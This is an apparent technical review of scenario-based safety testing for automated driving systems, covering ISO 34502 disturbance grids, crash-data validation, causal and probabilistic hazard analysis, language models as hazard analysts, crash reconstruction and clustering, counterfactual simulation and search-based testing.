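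The grid covers encounters between two road users. For more complex traffic, the association chains events. For example, a car ahead brakes, the ego vehicle swerves, and a third vehicle moves into the same space. The number of cases then grows quickly. When a car ahead brakes, each of five neighbouring spaces may be empty or occupied, which gives 2⁵ = 32 patterns before any of the other vehicles moves.

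This grid is part of a broader scheme that Japan proposed as an international standard, ISO 34502. The standard sorts disturbances by the part of the driving task they affect and describes the critical scenarios of each class in its own annex (ISO, 2022).

| Disturbance | Part of the task | How engineers list the causes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Recognising | By the physical principle of each sensor | Low sun turns the camera image white |
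| Traffic | Judging | By road layout and the movements of road users | A pedestrian enters the lane |
| Vehicle control | Operating | By the forces on the body and tyres | Crosswind on a wet bend |

Grouping perception disturbances by physical principle shortens the list to test. Low sun, oncoming headlights and reflections from a wet road can all turn a camera image white, so testers can treat them as interchangeable and pick one that is at least as severe as anything in the ODD. For vehicle control, the association counts a vehicle as controllable while it uses no more than 75% of the available grip. On a dry motorway with a friction coefficient of 0.75, that allows sideways forces of up to 0.56 g. A bend that meets Japanese design rules uses 0.11 g at 100 km/h, leaving 0.45 g for wind, bumps and evasive steering. On a wet road with a coefficient of 0.3, the same bend leaves only 0.12 g.

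Testers then combine the disturbances. They take a traffic scenario in which a competent and careful driver could avoid a collision, add low sun or a slippery road, and check that the ADS still avoids it. The missed pedestrian example combines a traffic disturbance with a perception disturbance.

METI's *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022), an announcement by Japan's economy ministry, states that this approach derives scenarios "without omission". That is reasonable for the three headings, since it is hard to think of a disturbance that doesn't affect recognising, judging or operating, but engineers may not have listed everything that belongs under them. The standard also applies only to limited-access highways and excludes misuse, cybersecurity and the human-vehicle interface, according to the scope statement published by BSI, the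 British standards body.

### Checking the grid against crashes

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association checked its vehicle scenarios against three sets of crash data.

| Data | What the association classified | Share that fits the grid |
|---|---|---|
| German motorways | 7,567 crashes | 6,787 (90%) |
| US controlled-access highways | 16 types of pre-crash situation | 6 types |
| Japanese roads, 2018–19 | About 1 million vehicle-to-vehicle "accident scenes" | 99.89% |

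Of the German crashes that don't fit, 49 (0.65%, which the document misprints as 0.006%) involved road layouts missing from the Japanese design rules. The other 731 involved illegal behaviour such as wrong-way driving, or obstacles, animals and other unpredictable factors. The association considers many of these hard for an ADS to prevent. But the ego vehicle can still meet a wrong-way driver, so someone has to decide whether it should brake, swerve or stop, and a scenario list that omits the encounter doesn't test its response.

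The Japanese figure is less impressive than it looks. Only 1,136 scenes count as uncovered, all because the crash record gives the other vehicle's behaviour as "other". Any other crash between two vehicles has a type of road, a direction of approach and a manoeuvre, so it fits a cell in the grid almost by definition. About 481,000 scenes, or 48%, fall into a single cell, in which both vehicles travel straight ahead in the same direction, away from intersections. That cell includes the closing-car example with or without the glare or the ladder sticking out behind the other car. The comparison is good evidence that the grid has no large gap in its basic manoeuvres, but it provides little information about the dangerous details within each cell.

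The association also deliberately leaves out situations that are not yet dangerous, such as following a vehicle whose load looks likely to fall. It believes manufacturers should compete on anticipating such dangers and considers uniform tests inappropriate.

### Vocabularies with rules

A grid with a column for every relevant detail would be too large to use. An ontology stores the details differently, as a formal vocabulary of things and relations with logical statements about them. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving*, built one for urban traffic, based on the six-layer model. It contains general statements, such as "every van is a vehicle", and facts about a particular scene, such as "object 7 is a van". Rules connect them. A rule for the pedestrian example could read

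$$\text{Van}(x) \wedge \text{Parked}(x) \wedge \text{Pedestrian}(y) \wedge \text{beside}(y, x) \Rightarrow \text{WeakRadarEcho}(y).$$

A program called a reasoner applies the rules to each scene and deduces which critical factors are present. Recordings contain coordinates instead of relations like "beside", so another program first has to calculate the relations.

Researchers can use an ontology to recognise scenarios or to generate them. Westhofen and colleagues used theirs to recognise scenarios in drone recordings of urban traffic. Analysts can then test whether a factor they thought dangerous is associated with worse criticality metrics. The paper's example is a kindergarten at pick-up time, which brings children to the roadside and might lead to harder braking. This factor is present well before any metric indicates danger. Earlier researchers used ontologies to automatically create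 scenes from which testers can derive scenarios.

Like a list of parameters, an ontology yields only combinations of what it contains, so one that omits electric scooters can't generate a scenario with a scooter. Westhofen and colleagues also criticise existing ontologies for reflecting their authors' views and knowledge. They argue that developers should justify each distinction, such as that between a bicycle and a personal mobility device, by its relevance to safety.

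### Testing the analyst's reasons

An expert who derives a scenario can explain why it is dangerous, so others can challenge the reasoning. In *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022), Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues propose using data to challenge it, as part of the criticality analysis of VVM, a successor project to PEGASUS. The analyst draws the assumed causes as a graph, in which an arrow marks a possible direct influence and a missing arrow means the analyst assumes there is none. The method then distinguishes the distribution of an outcome $Y$ when a condition is observed, $P(Y \mid X = x)$, from its distribution when someone brings the condition about and changes nothing else, $P(Y \mid \text{do}(X = x))$.

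Recorded driving data can make slippery roads look harmless, because snow reduces grip but also makes drivers slow down. Suppose drivers travel at 14 m/s in clear weather and 6 m/s when they see snow. Stopping within 30 m requires a deceleration of 3.3 m/s² from the higher speed and 0.6 m/s² from the lower one. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² on a dry road and 1.5 m/s² on a slippery one, drivers use about 40% of the available braking in both cases. But if the road becomes slippery in clear weather, because of black ice for example, a car travelling at 14 m/s needs more than twice the available braking to stop within 30 m.

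A causal model can also reveal that a cause is missing. If rain and frost explain only some of the slippery roads in the data, the model may lack another cause, such as spilled oil. Koopmann and colleagues then use the model to look for countermeasures. In their example, the developer excludes precipitation of at least 10 mm per hour at or below 0 °C from the ODD and checks whether this reduces the danger. The approach requires data on every factor in the graph and can't reveal a danger if the data show no sign of it.

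### Adding frequencies

Expert analysis by itself doesn't show how often a scenario occurs. The PEGASUS engineers therefore attached probabilities to the fault tree. Let $Z$ be the traffic situation, $H$ the hazard, $e_i$ the share of driving time in which environmental condition $i$ is present, and $\mu_i$ the probability that the condition causes an error that passes up the tree. With one product for each cut set $j$, they estimate

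$$P(H \cap Z) \le P(Z) \sum_j \prod_{i \in j} \mu_i e_i.$$

Suppose a pedestrian steps out and hesitates 30 m ahead once in 1,000 hours of driving. The sun is low and ahead 2% of the time and hides a pedestrian in one case out of ten. A van is parked in the relevant place 30% of the time and drowns out the radar echo in one case out of five. For this cut set, the formula gives

$$0.001 \times (0.1 \times 0.02) \times (0.2 \times 0.3) = 1.2 \times 10^{-7}$$

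per hour, or once in about 8 million hours. If the developer doesn't yet know the error rates, the method sets both to 1, and the estimate rises fiftyfold. The calculation also works in reverse: to get below $10^{-7}$ per hour, the two error rates must multiply to no more than 0.0167, compared with 0.02 now.

The formula gives an upper bound only if the tree contains every relevant cut set and the conditions are independent. An omitted cause adds nothing to the total, so a less thorough analysis makes the vehicle look safer. Glare and a closing gap, for example, may not be independent. If 10% of the pedestrians step out in low sun, the true rate is five times the estimate.

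### Language models as analysts

Hazard analysis takes a lot of specialists' time, and the result depends on which specialists take part. Large language models could help with both problems, since they can answer hundreds of guide-word questions quickly and have been trained on a great deal of writing about traffic. *Towards Automated Safety Requirements Derivation Using Agent-based RAG* (2025) reports that earlier researchers had language models perform STPA on automated emergency braking, but that most work of this kind relied on simple or improvised prompts. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy on models that engineers and researchers had built.

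In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report worse results from a larger test. They collected expert analyses of 3,000 cases from industry and tested nine language models on 1,000 of them. All the cases concern one malfunction, in which a car produces drive force that nobody asked for. The models had to describe the hazard and the people at risk, then rate the hazard under ISO 26262 by severity, exposure and controllability, meaning how easily people could still avoid the harm. These three ratings determine the safety level the developer has to meet.

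| Task | Best score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Naming the people at risk | 1.000 |
| Describing the event and its causes | 0.200 |
| Rating severity | 0.514 |
| Rating exposure | 0.318 |
| Rating controllability | 0.216 |
| Resulting safety level | 0.261 |

Another language model scored the first two tasks against the experts' texts, and its scores correlated strongly with those of certified engineers. The other four scores are macro-F1, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. The best model's accuracy on the safety level was 53%. Two human reviewers agreed on about 90% of the annotations, although they were reviewing existing analyses, which probably made agreement easier.

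Wu and colleagues conclude that the models generate hazards well but rate them poorly. Their figures only partly support this, since 0.2 is a low score for describing the event and its causes. The models often left out bends, slippery surfaces, poor visibility and surrounding traffic, which an engineer needs to turn a hazard into a scenario. Some of these details may have been missing from the scenarios the models were given. In one published example, the experts' text mentions a downhill road, but the scenario printed with it doesn't.

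Many of the rating errors were dangerous because they set the safety level too low. The models rated 14.9% of the cases that needed a special safety level as needing none. This rose to 41.0% when the prompt asked them to write out their reasoning first. A few simple rules based on speed, road type and position predicted the safety level better than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. GPT-5.5, the best of the nine models on this measure, is no longer the strongest available, and newer models may do better. The test is also only indirect evidence about functional insufficiencies in an ADS, because it covers a broken function in a car with conventional controls.

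One remedy is to test the model's scenarios in simulation, as *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) does with AI-generated layouts. A program flags any layout in which the navigation software violates its safety limits, links each failure to a triggering condition such as an obstructed view or a narrow passage, and keeps the layout and measurements as evidence for the safety case. This filters out scenarios that sound dangerous but cause no trouble in simulation, though it can't supply scenarios that the model never generates.

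Language-model tools for hazard analysis can also introduce errors. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to one such tool and finds hazards such as instructions that change between runs, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report released with unresolved errors. Each hazard leads to a constraint on the tool, as it would in an STPA of a vehicle component such as a brake.

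For an ADS without a driver, controllability matters much less, so the rating depends mainly on severity and exposure. No model scored above 0.318 on exposure. Human experts often have to estimate it too, though recorded traffic offers a way to measure it.

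## Extracting scenarios from crash records and driving data

Data-driven methods extract scenarios from recorded traffic. They can reveal dangers that no analyst would have listed, such as a ladder sticking out behind a car, if those dangers were recorded. Recordings of ordinary driving also show how often a situation occurs, so engineers can measure exposure instead of estimating it. Crash records alone can't show this because they leave out driving without a crash.

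### What each source records

Police reports cover many crashes but in little detail. In the United States, state analysts check reports on fatal crashes for consistency before the reports enter a national database, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System. *TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) built simulations from these records. Each record has 1,000 to 1,500 fields, some of them subjective and often incomplete. It gives the location, the damage, a reported speed and a rough direction of travel such as "turning left", but not each vehicle's position in the seconds before impact.

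In-depth studies send investigators to the scene. Britain's On-the-Spot study ran from 1999 to 2010, and its database has more than 2,000 variables. Its two teams had a direct link to the police and a police officer to drive them to crashes. Most researchers have no access to two other in-depth databases, Germany's GIDAS and China's CIDAS. *A Survey on Data-Driven Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicle Testing* (2022) found only one in-depth database freely open to the public, the Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS) of the US road safety agency NHTSA. A second NHTSA database, CIREN, holds more than 2,500 detailed reports with written accounts and scene diagrams, according to *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026).

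Many cars also carry an event data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* that these recorders typically cover only the last 5 to 10 seconds before a crash, often too short a time to show how the situation arose.

Naturalistic driving studies fit ordinary people's cars with sensors and record all their driving, including near-crashes. Drones and roadside sensors film one stretch of road from above. In highD, a set of drone recordings from German motorways, the average position error is below 3 cm. But a drone covers a small area for a short time, and fog or rain can spoil the recording. The recording also can't show what a camera on the ego vehicle would have seen, so a car driving into low sun looks the same as one that isn't.

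Only the logs of an ADS fleet contain the system's own sensor data and decisions. The most useful entries are often disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over or the system gives up control. Engineers can simulate what would have happened without the takeover. For 2019, Waymo counted 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones over 6.1 million miles, all with a low risk of injury.

A log records what the ADS perceived, which may differ from what was there. Zhu (2025), in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, developed an automatic procedure for reconstructing disengagements from Volkswagen's test drives. It takes the list of objects the vehicle perceived, adjusts their positions, selects the relevant ones, and corrects for phantom and missing objects. If the ADS lost sight of a pedestrian for a second, a program can fill the gap from the positions before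 and after. But a pedestrian the ADS never detected isn't in the list, so someone has to find them in the raw sensor data.

| Source | Main strength | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Police reports | Many real crashes | Motion before impact, minor crashes |
| In-depth studies | Causes, damage and injuries | Most crashes, ordinary driving |
| Naturalistic driving | Near-crashes and exposure | All but a few serious crashes |
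| Drones and roadside sensors | Precise paths of all vehicles in view | Other places, bad weather, the driver's view |
| ADS fleet logs | The system's own errors | Objects it never detected, roads it hasn't driven |

### Selecting and reconstructing events

Crash databases contain only events that went wrong, but engineers have to filter thousands of hours of ordinary driving recordings to find useful scenarios. A rule can extract every cut-in, or every moment with a time to collision (TTC) below 2 seconds, but it misses anything it doesn't describe. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, 2023) also covers anomaly detection. One technique uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a recording and then tries to restore it. The network restores familiar traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly, so a large error suggests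 a new kind of scenario. That scenario isn't necessarily dangerous, since a slow convoy of tractors would also produce a large error.

The next step is to work out how the vehicles moved. Suppose a car left 15 m of skid marks and then hit an obstacle at 5 m/s, which investigators can estimate from the damage. If it braked at 7 m/s², its speed at the start of the marks was

$$v_0 = \sqrt{5^2 + 2 \times 7 \times 15} \approx 15.3 \text{ m/s}.$$

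The grip of the road is uncertain, but this matters little: 6 m/s² gives 14.3 m/s and 8 m/s² gives 16.3 m/s.

The driver's reaction time matters more, but it leaves no mark on the road. If the driver took a second to react, the obstacle came into view about 30 m away, and an ADS that reacts in half a second and brakes equally hard stops almost 6 m short of it. If the driver also took only half a second, the obstacle came into view 23 m away, and the ADS hits it at 5 m/s, just as the driver did. The physical evidence fits both reaction times, so a test that assumes one of them may give the wrong result.

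### Grouping similar crashes

A thousand reconstructed crashes are too many to study individually, and many are nearly the same. Engineers therefore describe each crash by a list of features and use a clustering algorithm to group similar crashes.

Most crash features are categories, such as the type of road user or the state of the road, which makes some common algorithms unsuitable. The best known, k-means, represents each cluster by the average of its members. If an analyst codes a car as 1, a lorry as 2 and a motorcycle as 3, the average of a car and a motorcycle is a lorry. Zhang and colleagues point out that methods based on ordinary geometric distance don't work directly on such data, but analysts still use them. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns* (2025) converts the categories of 2,380 crashes of automated and partly automated vehicles into numbers and applies k-means to them,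 so its clusters depend partly on the arbitrary order of the codes.

A sounder method is k-medoids with the Hamming distance, which Nitsche, Thomas and colleagues (2017), in *Pre-crash scenarios at road junctions*, applied to crashes from the On-the-Spot study. The Hamming distance between two crashes $x$ and $y$ is the number of features on which they differ:

$$d(x, y) = \sum_{i} [x_i \neq y_i],$$

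where the bracket is 1 if the values differ and 0 if they match. The algorithm picks $k$ real crashes as centres, or medoids, and assigns every other crash to the nearest one. It then tries each member of a cluster as the new medoid and keeps whichever has the smallest total distance to the others. It repeats both steps until no medoid changes. Each medoid is a crash that happened, so it can serve directly as the cluster's representative.

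The result depends on which features the analyst includes. Take four invented crashes:

| Crash | Other road user | Ego manoeuvre | Road | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Car | Straight on | Dry | Low sun |
| B | Car | Straight on | Wet | Dark |
| C | Motorcycle | Turning right | Dry | Low sun |
| D | Motorcycle | Turning right | Wet | Dark |

Clustering on only the road user and the manoeuvre makes A and B identical and produces the clusters {A, B} and {C, D}, which give an engineer two traffic scenarios. Clustering on only the road and the light produces {A, C} and {B, D}, which give two triggering conditions, one of them glare. With all four features, A is equally far from B and C, so neither grouping is better than the other.

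Nitsche and colleagues started with 1,056 crashes and more than 400 variables. They dropped any variable that had the same value in over 95% of cases or was unknown in over 30%, and reduced the rest to 41. Clustering on all 41 gave no clear groups, so they used five: the worst injury, the shape of the junction, the first road user or object involved, the car's manoeuvre and the point of impact. They obtained 13 clusters for T-junctions and six for crossroads.

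To choose the number of clusters, they used the silhouette value, which compares a crash's average distance $a$ to its own cluster with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other cluster:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

A value near 1 means that a crash clearly belongs in its assigned group, and a negative value suggests that it belongs in another. The averages were 0.383 for T-junctions and 0.395 for crossroads, so many crashes did not clearly belong to one group.

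The researchers then looked for details that often occurred together within a cluster. One cluster contains only crashes with serious or fatal injuries, in which a car going straight on usually hit another vehicle with its front. In this cluster, "another vehicle turned right across the car's path" is associated with "single carriageway" at a confidence of 0.818 and a lift of 1.413. Confidence is the share of the turning crashes that happened on single carriageways, and lift is that share divided by the share for the whole cluster. The published figures correspond to 9 of the 11 turning crashes, compared with 22 of the 38 crashes in the cluster. The resulting scenario specifies a speed limit of 40 or 50 mph, but only five of the 11 turning crashes support this. The scenario describes a real kind of crash, but its details are based on too few cases to serve as limits for a test.

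This procedure can miss rare dangers at several points. A variable for spilled loads would have failed the 95% rule. The researchers also rejected any solution that contained a cluster of fewer than 30 cases. Their lighting categories distinguish daylight from darkness and lit streets from unlit ones but don't include low sun, so the clustering could not have identified glare.

*Intersection Two-Vehicle Crash Scenario Specification for Automated Vehicle Safety Evaluation* (2022) warns that clustering may hide rare but serious crashes in larger groups. It therefore first sorts crashes by their basic configuration, so that head-on crashes stay separate from the much more common rear-end ones, and then clusters the sequences of events. It measures the distance between two sequences by counting the events that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other.

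*The potential of clustering methods to define intersection test scenarios* (Sander and Lübbe, 2018) provides the strongest evidence against relying on representative crashes. Sander and Lübbe applied three clustering methods to 784 straight-crossing crashes and 453 left-turn crashes from the German data. Different sets of features led to substantially different numbers of clusters. They then simulated automatic emergency braking in every crash. Each set of features produced clusters that contained both avoided and unavoided crashes, and the medoids did not predict the most common outcome in their clusters. Small changes to a scenario could change the result. A representative crash can therefore stand for a kind of situation, but a developer can't infer from one passed test that the vehicle would avoid the other crashes in the cluster.

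### From a cluster to parameter ranges

Engineers can keep more of the variation by turning a cluster into a logical scenario. They measure the speeds, gaps and angles of all its members and must fit a joint probability distribution to them. If a cluster contains slow cars with short gaps and fast cars with long ones, separate distributions would also generate fast cars with short gaps, which nobody observed. The 2022 intersection study models the joint distribution with a Bayesian network, a graph that records which variables depend on which.

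A distribution fitted to crashes is also different from the distribution in traffic. If $\theta$ stands for the parameter values,

$$P(\theta \mid \text{crash}) \propto P(\text{crash} \mid \theta)\, P(\theta).$$

Suppose 1% of approaches to a slower car begin with a gap below 15 m, and human drivers crash in one in 10,000 of these approaches and one in a million of the others. A million approaches then lead to about two crashes, one of which begins with a short gap. Short gaps therefore account for about half of the crashes in the database but only 1% of approaches, so an engineer who used crash records to estimate how often short gaps occur would overestimate their frequency about fiftyfold.

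The first factor, $P(\text{crash} \mid \theta)$, describes human drivers. An ADS may fail at quite different values of $\theta$, which is one reason to search the parameter ranges for failures instead of only replaying the recorded values. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) performs such a search.

### Replacing the human driver

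Engineers can test whether an ADS would have avoided a crash by reconstructing the crash and simulating it with the ADS in place of one of the drivers. This method is called counterfactual simulation. In the best-known example, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested the software that Waymo was then using in its driverless taxis (*Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, 2021).

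The study began with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. Documents were available for 92, and one crash was excluded because the road had changed too much. The study then excluded vehicles that the Waymo car couldn't sensibly replace, such as motorcycles and heavy lorries, and roads that were unmapped or had speed limits above 45 mph. This left 72 crashes and 91 vehicles. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who had ordered the work or why.

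The researchers replaced one driver at a time and distinguished two roles. The initiator made the first surprising move, such as running a red light, and the responder had to react.

Replacing the human driver with the ADS without adjusting the timing would have made the test too easy. Suppose the original driver covered the last 200 m to a junction at 25 m/s, far above the limit, and arrived after 8 seconds. An ADS that keeps to 16 m/s arrives after 12.5 seconds, when the other car has gone. The researchers therefore shifted the timing so that the two vehicles would still have met if neither had reacted. The other vehicle started outside the ADS's sensor range and never took evasive action. The researchers ran each case five times and counted the worst result.

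| Role of the ADS | Cases | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the ADS from behind. In the four less severe cases, someone turned left across its path at the last moment. The ADS avoided 20 of the 32 responder crashes without braking or steering hard.

The perfect score for initiators is weaker evidence than it looks. The human initiators ran red lights, misjudged gaps or drifted out of their lanes, and an ADS that obeys signals and stays in its lane doesn't repeat those mistakes. The test provides little evidence about mistakes that only an ADS would make, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that an ADS may have different failure modes. They simulated average sensor performance and only dry roads, and left out most of the surrounding traffic,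 so nothing like the glare example could occur.

The responder result tests more, but it has no natural human comparison. The data exclude drivers who avoided a fatal crash in Chandler, so they include only human responders who failed. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) added a benchmark in a follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, which Waymo released in 2022 and SAE International published in April 2026. They compared the ADS with a model of a sober driver whose eyes are on the danger throughout, although nobody drives like that all the time.

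In the 16 conflicts that required urgent action, the ADS prevented 12 crashes and the model prevented ten. The ADS reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the model by 84%. The model started each conflict at the ADS's speed and position, so the comparison measures only the emergency response, not any benefit from careful driving beforehand. A difference of two crashes in 16 is small, and a slightly different reconstruction could reverse it. In Waymo's own simulator, at least, the ADS handled these emergencies about as well as a very attentive person.

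### Language models that read crash reports

Expert reconstruction is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. The first task is to extract the facts from the text. *AccidentSim* (2025) compared its language-model reader with two earlier tools, SoVAR and AC3R, on six fields, and matched or beat both on five. SoVAR identified the speed limit and the number of participants correctly in every report, but the driving actions in only 76%. AC3R identified the driving actions correctly in 44%. Errors in driving actions are particularly harmful because those actions determine how the simulated vehicles move.

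Xu and colleagues gave language models the narrower task of working out which vehicle hit which in 277 rear-end crashes from CISS and matching each vehicle to the right entry in its event data recorder. The models were correct in all 4,155 trials. On the 39 hardest cases, where several entries were possible matches, analysts without special training in reconstruction scored 92%. Using the models spares experts a tedious clerical step, but the task did not require reconstructing the vehicles' paths.

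TRACE attempts the whole conversion for crashes between two vehicles. It downloads the map of the crash site and asks a language model where each vehicle probably started, given the reported speeds, directions and damage. A program checks that the starting points lie on the road and that the vehicles face the right way, and sends any error back to the model. Salsabil and Elbaum ran it on 100 randomly chosen reports of fatal crashes:

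| Stage | Reports lost | Reports left |
|---|---|---|
| Site has an overpass or other vertical geometry | 17 | 83 |
| Information incomplete | 10 | 73 |
| Reported location inconsistent | 8 | 65 |
| Simulation produced no collision | 13 | 52 |

TRACE does not discard sites at random. It would discard sites like the one described in the previous section, where a camera comes out from under a bridge into low sun and loses track of a pedestrian.

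A reconstruction counts as verified if the simulated crash happens within 5 m of the reported location, each vehicle's point of impact is within two hours on a clock face of the reported one, and each vehicle turned or went straight as reported. The clock test accepts five of the twelve positions, so a hit on the front corner can count as a match for one in the middle of the bumper. Salsabil and Elbaum allow this margin because drivers often make last-second swerves that go unrecorded. The margin is sensible, but the test confirms only that roughly the right crash happened in the right place. It doesn't check whether the vehicles approached the crash realistically, which can decide whether an ADS passes, as the reaction-time example shows. *The Case for Negative Data* (2025) calls it unclear whether simulations made from crash reports are realistic enough to support a safety claim. It instead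 uses the reports directly, retrieving the most similar recorded case for a program that monitors the vehicle's safety.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents CrashSim, a system that transfers the patterns of real crashes to ordinary traffic rather than reproducing individual crashes. It starts from recorded 20-second city scenes. Guided by US statistics on crash types, a model that interprets images and text picks a conflict that could plausibly develop in each scene. CrashSim then retrieves a similar real crash from a small library and uses its timing and relative motion to steer a traffic simulation.

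The library corrects a common fault in artificial crashes. Drivers in real crashes usually notice the danger and brake before impact, but in scenarios from two competing generators, the other vehicles mostly kept accelerating into the conflict. CrashSim's vehicles slowed down much as real ones do, and its mix of crash types was more realistic. Peng and colleagues generated more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes this way and tested five planning programs on them. The differences between the programs were much clearer than in ordinary traffic.

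The real mix of crashes comes from human driving, so it is a good guide to what other drivers will do around an automated driving system (ADS). But if an ADS crashes mainly in situations that people find easy, a test set that matches human crash statistics will contain too few of those situations.

### Whose crashes reach the database

Crash databases also misrepresent human crashes. Xu and colleagues cite research showing that records in some US states omit alcohol in 30% to 50% of crashes with deaths or serious injuries. Police often never learn of minor crashes. Suppose a city has 100 rear-end crashes and 100 cyclist crashes a year, and the police learn of 50 rear-end crashes and 10 cyclist crashes. The database then contains five rear-end crashes for every cyclist crash, and a developer who allocates tests in that proportion will run too few tests involving cyclists.

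Serious crashes are rare even in large databases. Police in the United States recorded about 6.7 million crashes in 2019, roughly one for every half a million miles driven. About 28% of them involved an injury, and about 36,000 people died. Chandler had 107 fatal crashes in ten years, and splitting them by junction type, road user and weather soon leaves groups of one or two.

Adding crash data from other places enlarges the sample but changes the mix of crash types. Between 2010 and 2018, fatal crashes in the Phoenix area were less likely than those in the rest of the country to involve a single vehicle, and more likely to involve a pedestrian, cyclist or animal. Chandler had a larger share of crossing and turning crashes than the cities around it. Scanlon and colleagues call this the "ODD dilemma". A local sample fits the ODD but is small, while a national sample has to be filtered or reweighted,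 and there is no agreed way to do this.

Moving scenarios between countries is even harder. An engineer can mirror a British right-turn crash into an American left-turn crash, but the speed limits, junction layouts and drivers' habits remain British. Crash records also become outdated as cars change. Few of the cars in the Chandler crashes had automatic emergency braking, which may prevent some such crashes today and change the severity of others.

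Many recorded crashes have human causes, such as drink, fatigue or a phone. They are still useful if the ego vehicle takes the role of the road user responding to the driver at fault, since an ADS will share the road with drunk drivers for a long time. The larger gap is that crash records rarely include scenarios that people handle without noticing, such as following a car into low sun with a visor down. These scenarios rarely lead to crashes with human drivers, even if a camera fails in them every time.

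### Running the ADS silently

One way to find these scenarios is to install the ADS in a car that a person drives. The ADS receives live sensor data and plans what it would do, but its commands don't reach the brakes or steering. Engineers often call this shadow mode. A program compares the system's plan with the driver's actions and saves the recording when they differ, for example when the driver brakes firmly and the ADS would have kept its speed. The program can also look for contradictions in what the ADS perceives. If a car suddenly appears 20 m ahead in the same lane, it must have been nearby a moment earlier, so the ADS probably failed to detect it then.

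The comparison can expose an error even when the error doesn't coincide with a dangerous situation. In the first section's example, glare long enough to matter occurred once in 10,000 miles, and coincided with a fast approach to another car once in 10 million. A thousand cars that each drive 30 miles a day cover 30,000 miles a day, so they would meet such glare about three times a day. The comparison could expose the error whenever there was a car ahead that the system failed to detect. The dangerous coincidence would occur only about once in eleven months. Engineers could therefore discover the insufficiency within days and then work out in which traffic situations it would cause harm.

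Most differences between the driver's behavior and the ADS's are harmless. People roll through stop signs, exceed the limit and change lanes for no clear reason, so engineers must either filter the differences further or spend a long time reviewing them. The comparison also misses any hazard that both the driver and the ADS overlook, unless the sensor data later reveal it. The cars also need the same sensors, in the same positions, as the vehicle the developer wants to release.

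A more basic limit is that the human's actions determine what happens next. If glare hides the slower car from the ADS and the driver brakes, the gap stops shrinking, and two seconds later the ADS detects the car at a comfortable distance. The recording can't show that the ADS would have been 4 m from the bumper by then if it had been driving. To find that out, engineers have to rebuild the moment in simulation, give the ADS control, and vary the gap, the speeds and how long the glare lasts.

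## Searching a range of scenario parameters for failures

Once engineers have rebuilt the glare scenario in simulation, they need to find the parameter values at which the ADS fails, without running every combination. The ranges to search come from expert analysis or recorded data.

### The search problem

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, set the problem out formally. The search domain $D \subseteq \mathbb{R}^n$ contains every concrete scenario within the parameter ranges. A fitness function $F$ turns each simulated run into one or more numbers, such as a criticality metric. A test oracle $O$ turns those numbers into a verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The engineer wants to find the set

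$$D_{\text{fail}} = \{x \in D : O(F(x)) = 1\}.$$

In the closing-car example, $x$ consists of the ego vehicle's speed $v_e$, the other car's speed $v_l$, the gap $d$ and the length of the glare $g$. Suppose a very simple ADS holds its speed while the glare lasts and then brakes at 8 m/s². The smallest gap during the run is

$$F(x) = d - (v_e - v_l)\,g - \frac{(v_e - v_l)^2}{16},$$

and the oracle reports a failure if this is zero or less. At 16 m/s, 8 m/s and 20 m, the smallest gap is $16 - 8g$ metres, so the ADS fails once the glare lasts two seconds. Nobody can write down such a formula for a real ADS, because its detection, tracking and planning software all affect the result. Engineers treat it as a black box: they choose $x$, run the simulation and read off $F(x)$.

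A developer may want to find one failure to fix, map all the scenario parameter values that lead to failure, or estimate the probability of a failure on the road. A method that is good at one of these tasks can be poor at another.

### Choosing the tests in advance

The simplest search is a grid. Adding glare of 0 to 3 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds to the 4,510 combinations of speeds and gap gives 139,810 scenarios. At 30 seconds per simulation, running them all takes about seven weeks on one computer.

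Sorokin, Safin and Nejati used a grid search to test an industrial valet parking system in a scenario where a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. They varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts to walk. With 25 values for each, the 15,625 runs took about 43 hours, and the system failed in 558 of them (3.6%). At the same pace, a fourth parameter with 25 values would raise the time to about 45 days, and a fifth to about three years.

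The number of random runs needed to find a failure depends on the share $f$ of the search domain that fails, not directly on the number of parameters. The chance that $n$ random runs all miss the failing share is $(1-f)^n$. By the same arithmetic as for crash-free miles, about $3/f$ runs give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure: 83 runs if 3.6% of the domain fails and 3,000 if 0.1% does. An extra parameter that has no effect multiplies the size of a grid by 25 but doesn't change the number of random runs needed. If the ADS fails only when the extra parameter lies in one tenth of its range, however, the failing share drops tenfold and random sampling needs ten times as many runs.

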